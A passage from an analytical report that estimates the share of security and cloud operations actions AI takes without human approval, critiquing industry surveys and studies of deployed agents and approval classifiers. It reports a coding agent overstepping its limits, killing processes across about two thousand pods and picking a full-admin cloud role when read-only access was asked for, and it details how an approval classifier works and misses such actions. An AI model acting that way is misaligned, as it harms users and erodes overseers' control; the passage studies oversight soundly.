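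The CISOs and analysts surveyed may work for different firms. Nothing in the methodology of Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) suggests that it paired a CISO with an analyst from the same company. If 18% of the CISOs' firms allow independent action and 9% of the analysts' firms do, both groups answered correctly. The firms could easily differ in this way, because a company that has automated most of its security work, or outsourced it, still has a CISO but may employ few analysts who could answer a survey.

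Analysts could be wrong instead. On the invented day in the first section, software closed 1,300 alerts and analysts handled 700. An analyst working through the 700 has no particular reason to notice the other 1,300. The executive, who signed the contract and reads the monthly report, might know more about those 1,300. Or both could be right about the same firm, if the analyst was thinking of the investigation tool she uses and the executive of all the company's tools, including its email filter.

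Executives made up 29% of the sample, or about 450 people, while operators, analysts and incident responders made up 8%, or about 120, so the 9% probably represents 11 people. A nine-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance between two random samples of those sizes, but even with random sampling, the two groups may work at different firms. Executives, managers and team leads made up about three-quarters of the sample, so the headline figure of 14% mostly reflects management's view.

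Other surveys have found similar gaps on different questions. Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 security professionals for Exabeam (2025), a security company. Help Net Security's *One in three security teams trust AI to act autonomously* reports that 38% of the executives were willing to let AI act independently in cyber defense, while 10% of the analysts trusted it to act on its own. These answers describe the respondents' own attitudes, so they can't be mistaken in the way that a CISO's account of what software does in her SOC can be. The result makes it more plausible that executives grant autonomy more readily than analysts do, but it doesn't show that executives misreport how much they have granted.

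*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), from the security training organization SANS Institute, reports that 59% of security leaders thought management paid close attention to hiring and retention in the SOC, while 32% of practitioners agreed. Crowley writes that the two groups describe the same organization. But the 69 leaders answered a parallel survey, separate from the 444 practitioners (SANS Institute, 2026), so his reading has the same weakness as Darktrace's. The 27-point gap is much too large to be explained by the small number of leaders, but it may not reflect disagreement within organizations.

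The pattern reverses in a second SANS survey, where 7% of practitioners using AI called their deployment fully autonomous. Among leaders using AI, 44% chose early production, 25% a pilot and 28% mature production, and one person called AI mission-critical. Those answers cover nearly all the leaders, so at most one can have chosen full autonomy. This is weak evidence, because only about 40 leaders answered and, at the practitioners' rate, only about three of them would have chosen it. Still, it suggests that "executives exaggerate autonomy" is too simple as a general rule.

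### Self-description, use and confidence

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, July 2026) covers that second survey, which had 536 responses from IT and security professionals, plus a separate module for 57 senior leaders. All 536 said their organizations were using AI or planning to, so the survey is a poor guide to how many organizations use AI. Backslash, a security company, sponsored it. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for security operations. The report discusses AI's failures at length and someone else designed the questionnaire, so there is no obvious sign that his job affected the numbers.

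Three of its figures could pass for autonomy shares.

SANS asked, "How would you characterize your AI deployment maturity?", and 7% of the roughly 418 respondents using AI, or about 29 people, chose "Fully Autonomous (AI operates with very little oversight)" from five answers. A deployment can be part of daily operations, essential to security and autonomous all at once, but the percentages add up to 99%, which suggests that respondents could pick only one answer. Some people with very autonomous systems may therefore have chosen "mission-critical" (11%) or "mature production" (27%). "Very little oversight" is also subjective. One manager might use it for a system whose actions an analyst audits every week, while another might call that a lot of oversight.

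The second figure is the 39% who named automated incident response as a use of AI. It counts organizations with a certain kind of tool, which could include automated tools that never contain an attack without approval. Such a tool might only open a ticket and notify the person on call, or it might prepare an isolation and wait for an analyst to click.

The third figure is the 37% who expressed confidence in AI's incident-response decisions "without human interaction". SANS asked how confident people were but had them answer by ticking boxes, so a tick could mean anything from a mild inclination to complete confidence. Threat classification got the most ticks, at 49%. Only 30% ticked confirming that a threat is real, which is odd because a sensible incident response depends on the threat being real. Bromiley says these answers show where practitioners are most willing to let AI act without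 review. That claims more than the question supports, because a person can be confident in a system that her employer forbids to act, or doubt one that already acts every day.

Vendors have read even more into the same figures. In *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, written for the automation company Swimlane, Robbins (2026) notes that 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings in AI's detection or response and concludes that only 37% trust it. This is just 100 minus 63, and people can find serious faults in a tool and still trust it for some jobs. The result happens to match the 37% on incident-response confidence, which makes the mistake harder to spot. Robbins also calls the 39% "automated action adoption", although it is the share of organizations that named a use.

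In Crowley's survey of SOCs, published in June and distributed by the security company Horizon3.ai, SANS asked 444 practitioners, "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?" Thirty-six percent said yes, and another 43% said they used such tools outside the defined workflow, so 79% used AI in total. The rest said that the tools were prohibited or that they did not know.

The 36% figure does not measure autonomy, because a defined workflow may require approval for every step. The 43% do not necessarily have uncontrolled AI taking actions either. Crowley describes analysts using AI tools individually, with no structure for checking the results, and his main worry is that they will follow bad advice. But an analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot, reads the answer and then disables an account has made the decision and taken the action herself, even if the advice was bad.

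### Review before closure

Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) covers approval more directly. It reports on a ViB survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Kohgadai directs product marketing at Prophet. The oversight figures describe only the 40 percent of respondents, about 100 people, who run AI in their SOC.

Of these AI users, 57% require a human to review every verdict before closure. This is one of the few survey answers that can be converted into a share of actions. If respondents answered accurately, AI closes no alerts on its own in those SOCs. Fixed rules might still close some, and the review policy doesn't cover alerts that never get a verdict. Across the whole survey, the average organization leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated.

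The other 43% of AI users do not require review of every verdict, but the survey does not show what share they leave unreviewed. Forty percent of AI users have senior analysts check a sample. Respondents could choose more than one method, so some of that 40% may also be among the 57% who require review of every verdict. If analysts check the sample only after closure, those closures still count as autonomous.

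Kohgadai also reports what AI may do with its conclusions:

- In 44% of cases, it recommends actions and a person carries them out.
- In 30%, it carries out low-risk actions automatically.
- In 13%, it also carries out medium-risk actions automatically.
- In 13%, it is limited to read-only triage.

In Prophet's survey, 43% of AI users let it carry out something by itself, about three times Darktrace's 14%. Most of the difference may come from the denominator, since Darktrace's percentage covers its whole sample and Prophet's covers only the 40% who run AI. As a share of everyone Prophet surveyed, the figure is about 17%. The samples and questions still differ, so the closeness of 17% and 14% could be luck, but the surveys conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

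No AI user in Prophet's survey reported full unsupervised autonomy, whereas 7% in Bromiley's called their deployments fully autonomous. If the true rate among Prophet's hundred or so AI users were 7%, the chance of a random sample including none would be less than one in a thousand. Wording is a better explanation, since Bromiley's definition allowed "very little oversight" and Prophet's allowed none. In Splunk's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, 84% of organizations called their approach AI-assisted or AI-augmented "rather than fully autonomous", but a SOC can choose that description and still let software close half its alerts.

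Questions about what people want produce very different numbers from questions about what they do. Torq's *AI SOC Report Digital Infographic 2026* (2026), from a company that sells an AI platform for SOCs, reports that only 3% want human approval on everything. That is far below the 57% who require review of every verdict. Torq's own figures show a similar gap, with 92% confident in AI for containment and 37% using it for that. According to Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026), 72% of teams are comfortable with fully autonomous AI on incidents of medium severity and below, which make up most of a SOC's volume. This figure measures comfort, so it does not show that AI already handles most of the volume alone in 72% of SOCs.

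Suppose a security operations center (SOC) lets AI close obvious false alarms and quarantine suspicious emails by itself, but requires approval before AI isolates a computer or disables an account. The table lists survey answers the SOC could truthfully give.

| Survey item | Truthful answer | Respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Darktrace: level of autonomy | "High" or "medium" | 14% or 70% |
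| Bromiley: deployment maturity | "Mature production", or "fully autonomous" if its manager thinks oversight is light | 27% or 7% of AI users |
| Bromiley: uses of AI | Automated incident response | 39% |
| Crowley: AI a defined part of operations | Yes | 36% |
| Kohgadai: what AI may do | Carry out low-risk actions automatically | 30% of AI users |
| Torq: using AI for containment | Yes, if quarantining an email counts | 37% |

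If the number of quarantined emails rose from ten a day to ten thousand, the share of actions taken without human approval would change a great deal, but these survey answers would stay the same.

### Cloud operations

Surveys of cloud teams have similar problems, and another is that "AI agents" often includes agents whose work has little to do with infrastructure. In November and December 2025, the research firm Y2 surveyed 919 senior leaders for Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026). All were responsible for AI agents at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Dynatrace sells software for monitoring cloud systems and AI agents. The agents covered by the survey are used for work ranging from IT operations to customer service and legal work.

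The report describes its headline figure, 69%, in two ways. In large type, it is the share of agentic AI decisions that humans verify, which would leave 31% with no human verification. In the accompanying text, humans validate decisions "for more than two-thirds of respondents", which makes it a share of respondents. If the second description is right, the survey does not measure the proportion of decisions that humans verify.

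Even the first description would leave two gaps. First, verification can happen after a decision has taken effect, and the same passage lists data-quality checks and logs among the means of validation, some of which don't need a person. Second, the 919 leaders presumably estimated the percentage, since few of them could have counted every decision. The stated margin of error, 3.2 points either way, covers only random sampling error, not mistakes in the leaders' estimates.

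A second figure changed between the report and the press release. In the report, 13% of respondents are building only autonomous agents, 23% only human-supervised ones, and 64% both. In its January release, Dynatrace (2026) describes the 13% as organizations that "use fully autonomous agents". This wording omits "solely" and refers to use, although the report's figure is for building. Adding the 13% and the 64% gives 77% who are building at least some autonomous agents. Dynatrace instead adds the 64% to the 23% in the release, and reports that 87% are building or deploying agents that require supervision. Both sums are correct, but they could give readers opposite impressions of the industry.

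Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) asked 205 infrastructure security leaders how often AI systems make infrastructure changes without human oversight. Teleport sells software for controlling access to infrastructure, and Eleven Market Research conducted the interviews for it by telephone in December 2025. Of the respondents, 43% said at least monthly, 12% said never and 7% did not know. The remaining 38% presumably gave some lower frequency, in which case AI has changed infrastructure without oversight at some point in about four in five of the organizations surveyed.

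This survey question is the closest to the subject because it concerns changes that took effect, but it measures how often AI makes changes without oversight, not what share of all changes those are. If two companies each make 10,000 infrastructure changes a month, and AI makes one unattended change at the first and 9,000 at the second, both count toward the 43%, although their shares are 0.01% and 90%. The question also doesn't define "oversight", so leaders might disagree about whether a change made under standing approval is unattended. Teleport has a commercial interest in buyers worrying about unattended AI, which is another reason to want the full distribution of answers.

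*The Kubernetes Automation Trust Gap No One Talks About* (2026) reports a survey of 321 people who manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across groups of servers, at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. CloudBolt, which sells tools for tuning Kubernetes, conducted the survey in March 2026 with the research company Gather. Of the respondents, 59% said they deployed software to production without manual approval. Only 27% said that when a system recommends cutting a live application's processing power or memory, the change is typically applied automatically within set limits.

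| What typically happens to the recommendation | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Applied after review | 39.2% |
| Applied automatically within set limits | 27.1% |
| Reviewed, sometimes applied | 23.1% |
| Reviewed, rarely applied | 6.9% |

The three answers that involve review add up to 69%, slightly below the 71% in CloudBolt's headline. Similar organizations, and often the same ones, automate deployment but hold back on automating memory changes. CloudBolt's respondents explain that a bad deployment is visible and easy to undo, whereas too little memory may cause trouble only during a rare surge in traffic. A single autonomy level for "cloud operations" would hide this difference. The 59% may include deployments of code that a colleague had already reviewed, so it probably overstates how many organizations let changes through without human approval.

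CloudBolt also found a gap between roles. Engineering directors trusted automation about equally for deployment and for managing processing power and memory, while the teams that keep services running trusted it less for managing processing power and memory. Dynatrace (2026) reported in August that half of site reliability engineers, who do this work, use AI for automated incident response. Like Bromiley's 39%, that figure measures use.

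### From organizations to actions

Converting a share of organizations to a share of actions requires two more numbers, which none of these surveys provides. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 14 allow AI to act independently, as in Darktrace's headline. Half of the actions at those 14 firms are autonomous, and the other 86 firms take no autonomous actions.

If every firm takes 100 actions, the 14 firms take 1,400, of which 700 are autonomous. All the firms together take 10,000, so the autonomy share is 7%. The same survey answers would give a share of 31% if each of the 14 firms took 1,000 actions and the others still took 100. The 14 firms would then take 14,000 actions, of which 7,000 would be autonomous, out of a total of 22,600.

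In general, if $p$ is the proportion of firms that allow autonomy, $a$ the autonomy share inside those firms, and $r$ the number of actions such a firm takes for each action at another firm, then

$$\text{overall share} = \frac{p\,r\,a}{p\,r + (1-p)}$$

With $p$ fixed at 14%, the result depends almost entirely on the unknown numbers.

| Activity of the 14 firms, relative to the others | 10% of their actions autonomous | 50% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
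|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as active | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Equally active | 1.4% | 7% | 12.6% |
| Ten times as active | 6.2% | 31% | 56% |

A tenfold difference in activity is plausible. In Kohgadai's survey, the median organization receives roughly 100 alerts a day, but the mean is close to 1,000 because a few very large organizations raise it. The half of organizations at or below the median can therefore receive at most about 5% of all alerts. The survey also reports that 27% of organizations receive 500 or more alerts a day, which, given the same median and mean, implies that this group receives at least 83% of the total.

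By a rough calculation from these figures, the share of alerts closed autonomously depends heavily on which 14% of firms allow autonomy. If those firms were all in the smaller half, they would receive at most 1.4% of alerts, but if they were the largest 14%, they would receive at least 43%. If they closed half of their alerts autonomously, the overall share would be at most 0.7% in the first case and at least about 22% in the second. Neither number is an estimate of the real share, because the calculation combines alert volumes from one survey with permissions from another, and alerts are only one class of action.

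Some evidence suggests that busier organizations automate more. In CloudBolt's survey, 21% of organizations running 100 or more clusters had fully automated the tuning of processing power and memory, compared with 17% of the whole sample. Larger organizations were also more likely to apply changes automatically. If security operations follow the same pattern, the share of actions taken without human approval is higher than an estimate that assumes all firms are equally active would suggest. However, the difference in CloudBolt's data is modest and comes from a different kind of work.

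The assumption that the other 86 firms take no autonomous actions is probably also wrong. Darktrace asked about AI, but a SOC whose AI always waits for approval may still have fixed playbooks that isolate computers automatically. If 20% of actions at those 86 firms came from such playbooks, and all firms were equally active, the overall share would be 24% instead of 7%. More than two-thirds of the autonomous actions would then come from firms that Darktrace classes as not allowing AI to act independently.

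Dynatrace may have asked each firm what percentage of its decisions people verify, but the average of those answers can differ from the share of all decisions verified, because firms make different numbers of decisions. If one company verifies 90% of its 100 decisions and another verifies 40% of its 10,000, the average of their answers is 65%, but people verify 4,090 of the 10,100 decisions, or about 40%.

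## Studies of deployed agents and alert-triage systems

Counting events in the records of deployed systems avoids some of the weaknesses of survey answers. A few groups have done this and published their methods. The broadest study covers all kinds of AI agents, and the ones closest to security each cover a single product.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines nearly a million tool calls. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and other firms build agents on them through its public API, which lets software send requests to the models.

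1. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from this traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. It sampled single calls because it has no reliable way to tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same session.
2. Claude read each call in context, including the customer's standing instructions to the model and the conversation up to that point.
3. Claude then classified the call. It judged whether a person was involved, whether any safeguard applied, whether the action could be undone and how complex the goal was, and it could answer that something was impossible to infer. It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.
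4. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters, averaged their scores, and left out clusters with too few calls or customers. Privacy rules kept its staff from reading the sampled records, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

By these labels, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73%, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

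With a sample this large, random error on the 73% would be under a tenth of a percentage point if the calls were independent. Any serious error would come from the labels. Staff checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This can easily happen when a program sends Claude a customer's message to moderate, because the transcript then contains human writing even though nobody is directing the agent. Correcting such mistakes would only lower the 73%, so it is an upper bound, and at least about 27% of the calls had no apparent human involvement.

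The word "apparent" matters because a tool call is only a request. If an agent asks to restart a server, the customer's software may hold the request until an engineer approves it, and Anthropic would not necessarily see that approval. Some of the 27% may also be calls that Claude could not judge. The 27% is therefore a floor for calls with no visible person, though a person may still have approved some of them.

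Involvement is also much weaker than approval. If an engineer types "fix the failing test" and the agent makes 30 tool calls while she is at lunch, she is involved because she set the task and will read the result, but she approved none of the calls. Of the five user roles that Feng and colleagues define, the collaborator and the consultant take an active part in the work without necessarily approving each action. The share of calls that nobody approved could therefore be far above 27%, and the study provides no way to narrow the range.

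A person was visibly involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The share without a visible person was therefore 13% on the simplest tasks and 33% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks. If customers moved on to harder tasks, overall involvement would fall even if people supervised each kind of task as before.

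The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls, and any number of them, from none to all, could be among the 27% with no visible person involved. The figure is also a poor guide to how many actions have serious consequences. Most containment actions would fall outside the 0.8% because isolating a computer or disabling an account is usually reversible, but isolating or disabling the wrong one can stop a business for a day.

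The sample is a weak basis for estimates about cloud and security work. It covers one model provider, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates this concentration, because the rest of the calls came from other fields. Coding agents also make many calls per task, so a sample of calls overrepresents them.

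Anthropic lists a few clusters that are close to cloud and security work. Deploying fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk, while automated monitoring of system health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Simulated attacks that steal credentials and gain extra permissions scored 8.3 for autonomy. The scores allow comparisons between actions, but they don't give the percentage of actions that agents took alone. Anthropic cannot separate live use from tests, and it believes that several of its riskiest clusters are security evaluations. An estimate of the share of security actions taken without approval, if based on this data, could therefore partly reflect how often researchers test Claude.

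### Approval habits in coding agents

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. These commands can affect much more than the developer's files. In two incidents inside Anthropic, an automated check stopped the agent. In the first, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the second, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control.

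At the time of the February study, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. Users could instead turn on full auto-approval. Those with fewer than 50 past sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

The share of actions that ran without approval is probably higher than the share of sessions on full auto-approval, since people have most reason to turn off approval prompts when a task is long. Suppose experienced users run 100 sessions, of which 40 are fully auto-approved and have 50 actions each, while the other 60 have 20 actions each. The auto-approved sessions then contain 2,000 of the 3,200 actions, or about 63%.

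Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in (human on the loop). That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

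The reasons for interrupting make the 9% less reassuring as a measure of supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had already got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is that an action looked dangerous.

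### Whether routine acceptance is oversight

When Claude Code asks for permission, users nearly always approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an acceptance rate of 93%, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If one proposed command in a thousand were dangerous and users rejected only those, they would still approve 99.9%. Rejected plans are also weak evidence of oversight, because a user may reject a safe plan she dislikes. Judging whether approval works as oversight requires knowing what share of dangerous commands people reject.

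Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its classifier, which automatically allows or blocks actions.

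| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Engineers at work may do better than the testers, who were using a practice environment where a bad command could not have destroyed anything they cared about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while announcing that the classifier would replace most prompts. But the effect is so large that if engineers working on their own systems caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them.

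So routine acceptance seems to be real approval but poor oversight. The experiment supports Ghanem's doubts about approving every action at high volume and suggests a system with a low autonomy share can still have very little protection.

The 97% also leaves out every action for which no prompt appeared. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules are broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program to run allows nearly anything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or change a cloud account. Such rules give standing approval,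 and probably few users thought through everything they were permitting.

### An AI model in place of the approver

Anthropic's classifier is part of a setting called auto mode. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans, except where users or administrators had fixed another setting. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check, and users' narrower rules still apply. The classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands and anything that contacts an outside service.

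Anthropic calls the classifier a "substitute for a human approver". A fast first pass gives only a yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons through the case and decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence the decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

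The two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions across 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

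The table shows how the definition in the first section applies to each way that an action can go ahead in Claude Code.

| How the action goes ahead | What decides at that moment | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts a prompt | The user | No |
| The user earlier chose "don't ask again" or wrote a rule | The rule | Yes, under standing approval |
| Auto mode, reading files or editing within the project | A fixed rule | Yes |
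| Auto mode, most other actions | The classifier | Yes |
| Bypass mode | Nothing | Yes |

The change of default must have raised the autonomy share in Claude Code considerably, and it may also have made the product safer. Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. Still, the two results agree, so it would be a mistake to treat a rising autonomy share as a rising level of danger. Anthropic nevertheless advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

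Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar system. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small model that reviews an action just before it runs. The model can open files to see what a command would do, since running a script might be safe or disastrous depending on its contents. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reasons and often finds a safer way to do the job without asking the user.

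The reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and most actions never reach it, because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage. These figures allow a rough bound on the autonomy share. Let $r$ be the fraction of all actions that the model reviews, and suppose that the agent asks the user only after a block. Then

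$$\text{share of actions put to a person} \le 0.04\,r$$

If the model reviewed every action, people would decide on at most 4% of them, so the autonomy share would be at least about 96%. If it reviewed one action in ten, the autonomy share would be at least 99.6%. As with any count of tool calls, many of these actions only look something up.

Gomes and McPeak also report that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. This is a share of chats, so it can't be used as the share of actions that people approved. A chat with one interruption and 200 actions counts the same as a chat with one interruption and three actions. They add that some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. If each of those blocks had required a person's decision, the new setting would have raised these customers' autonomy share from about 60% to above 96%.

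### An agent that investigates and reports

The security studies deal with narrower tasks. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which looks for parts of an attack that existing alerts missed. Microsoft has deployed the agent to tens of thousands of organizations. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender's AI Hunter* reports that the agent has run in customers' systems since February and that many customers may not know about it.

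The agent starts without a human request. Every few minutes, a scheduled job selects high-priority incidents ("incident" is Microsoft's term for a group of related alerts). A language model chooses which records to search, and the software builds a timeline of what the affected users and computers did. The agent then repeats the search for any new suspicious accounts or machines it finds. Next, the model proposes explanations, including innocent ones such as routine administration, and looks for evidence for and against each. It does this twice, using the second round to follow up on the first. If it finds malicious activity that the original alerts did not cover, it writes a new alert and adds it to the analysts' queue.

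The alert may recommend isolating a computer or resetting a password, but the agent does neither, and it does not triage incidents. Security Point Break describes the agent as working without a human in the loop, which is true of its investigations. The agent's autonomy share is close to 100% if each search counts as an action. For containment, the share is undefined because the agent takes no containment actions, so the denominator is zero.

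Agents like this can lower a SOC's autonomy share. Suppose software closes 600 of a team's 1,000 alerts, a share of 60%. If a detection agent adds 150 alerts and people handle all of them, the share falls to 52%, even though the team is using more AI.

Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and judged 871 of them correct, a precision of 80.1%. The grades came from 208 organizations, and the ten that contributed most supplied 23%, so a few customers did not determine the result. But customers probably graded only a small minority of the alerts. The agent raised alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and Freitas and Gharib calculated its running costs from 90,000 incidents. If the 15% applies to those incidents, they produced at least 13,500 alerts, and the graded alerts would equal at most 8% of that number. Customers may be more likely to grade an alert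 that impressed or annoyed them.

Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the agent missed. To test this, the researchers took ten complex incidents, hid the alerts from one phase of each attack and checked whether the agent could find the hidden activity in the remaining records. With a newer model, GPT-5.4, the agent found about two-thirds of it, and 97% of what it reported was correct. The test was small, and Microsoft's own experts graded the results. It still shows that an agent with high precision can miss a third of the hidden activity, which would matter a great deal if a SOC let it close incidents as well as report them.

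### Learning from analysts which alerts to close

The result closest to a true autonomy share comes from *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, a preprint by two researchers at Sophos and one at Flare, another security company (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025). They built a system that predicts what an analyst would do with an alert and closes the alert if the analyst would almost certainly do nothing.

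At Sophos, analysts review a list of alerts and place the worrying ones in an investigation, which they send to the customer with suggested remedies. They close the others as benign. The system estimates the chance that an analyst would investigate a new alert, mainly from what analysts did with similar ones. For each category of alert $c$, it calculates

$$f_c = \frac{\text{alerts in category } c \text{ that analysts investigated}}{\text{alerts in category } c \text{ that analysts triaged}}$$

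over the past day, week and month. It does this for the customer concerned and for all customers together. It calculates similar rates for the users and computers named in the alert, and checks how long it has been since that kind of alert last appeared.

The different periods let the system detect changes. Suppose analysts at one company triaged 200 alerts about unfamiliar logins last month and investigated 4, a rate of 2%. At that rate, a new alert of this kind is probably harmless. But if they investigated 3 of the 5 that arrived today, the one-day rate is 60%, which suggests an attack may be under way. A model trained on past alerts combines these rates into a score. If the score is below a threshold, the software closes the alert before it reaches the analysts' queue.

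In six months of live use, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, or roughly 1.9 million. These figures provide almost everything needed to calculate an autonomy share: a class of action (resolving an alert), a period, and a denominator (all alerts processed). People set the threshold, but no one approved the individual closures. The 61% covers only one managed service, and only the alerts left after other software had removed duplicates and applied fixed filtering rules. It also can't be compared directly with the 52% of cases that Sophos later said its AI closed, because a case can contain many alerts.

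Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%, which by the usual definition is the share of alerts worth investigating that the system closed. In the six months of data they used to develop the system, analysts had investigated 161,886 of 1,202,868 alerts, or 13.5%. If the same proportion of the 3.1 million live alerts deserved investigation, the system would have wrongly closed about 5,700 of those roughly 417,000 alerts, or around 31 a day across all customers.

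About 0.3% of the closures would then be mistakes, compared with 9.2% in the test by Khanna and colleagues. Most of that gap could come from the different mix of alerts rather than a better system. About 61% of the detections in their test were malicious, so a program that closed everything would have been wrong about 61% of the time, compared with 13.5% at Sophos. An error rate for closed alerts also depends on how people find the errors, since an attack that nobody notices is not counted.

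The system makes these decisions with an older kind of machine learning, not a language model, so whether the 61% counts as *AI* autonomy depends on the definition of AI. Its best evidence is analysts' recent decisions, but analysts no longer judge the alerts it closes. If it closed nearly all alerts of some type for months, it would have few recent human decisions to learn from when that type became dangerous. Sending analysts a random sample of the alerts it could close would reduce this risk and slightly lower the autonomy share.

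### Steps before a person intervenes

Another measure of autonomy is how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked practitioners about this in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a broader study of how firms build agents. They interviewed 20 teams and collected survey responses from 306 practitioners, then limited the main analysis to 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most 10 before human intervention, and 47% said fewer than 5.

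The paper presents this as evidence that firms keep their agents under close control. They may well do so, but a short run of steps is compatible with a high autonomy share. If an agent takes $k$ steps alone and a person then approves one, the share of steps without approval is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

This share is 80% when the agent takes 4 steps alone and 91% when it takes 10. What happens at the intervention matters more than the number of steps before it, and "intervention" could describe two different cases. The person may approve a change after steps that were all searches, as in the first section's example of a dozen queries before one approved isolation. Or the person may only read the finished result, by which time the agent may have made ten changes.

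The sample is also small and far from random, as Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events on AI agents, an online course and professional networks. Even a random sample of 60 would give the 68% figure a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The agents came from 26 fields, including banking and human resources. The researchers warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They collected the data between April and November 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor made automated review their default.

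The interviews are more useful for cloud operations because they describe how teams handle changes to production systems. One team's agent for site reliability engineering can read production systems but not modify them, and it writes bug reports for engineers. At another firm, the agent recommends an action and engineers carry it out. Neither agent makes autonomous changes to production, however many other steps it takes. A third team, which uses an agent for infrastructure maintenance, lets it explore freely in a sandbox and runs rule-based checks before its work reaches production. The resulting changes are autonomous only if no engineer has to approve them.

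## What change logs show about automated cloud changes

A change log, unlike interviews and surveys, records at least part of what happened to each change, along with its author and any reviewers. Large companies and public code repositories have millions of these entries.

The logs cover cloud systems because many teams describe their systems in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. A file might specify that a web service runs on six servers and that only two of them may reach the database. A tool such as Terraform compares the files with what is running and changes the running systems to match. An engineer can therefore add a server by editing the file.

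### From proposal to production

A typical change goes through five steps.

1. A person or a program edits the files and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the edit to the team's shared copy.
2. Software tests the proposal.
3. A reviewer reads the edit and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes.
4. A person or an automatic rule merges the edit into the shared copy.
5. A pipeline, which is a fixed sequence of automated steps, puts the new version into production, often on a few machines first. With Terraform files, this is the step that creates, alters or deletes anything in the cloud.

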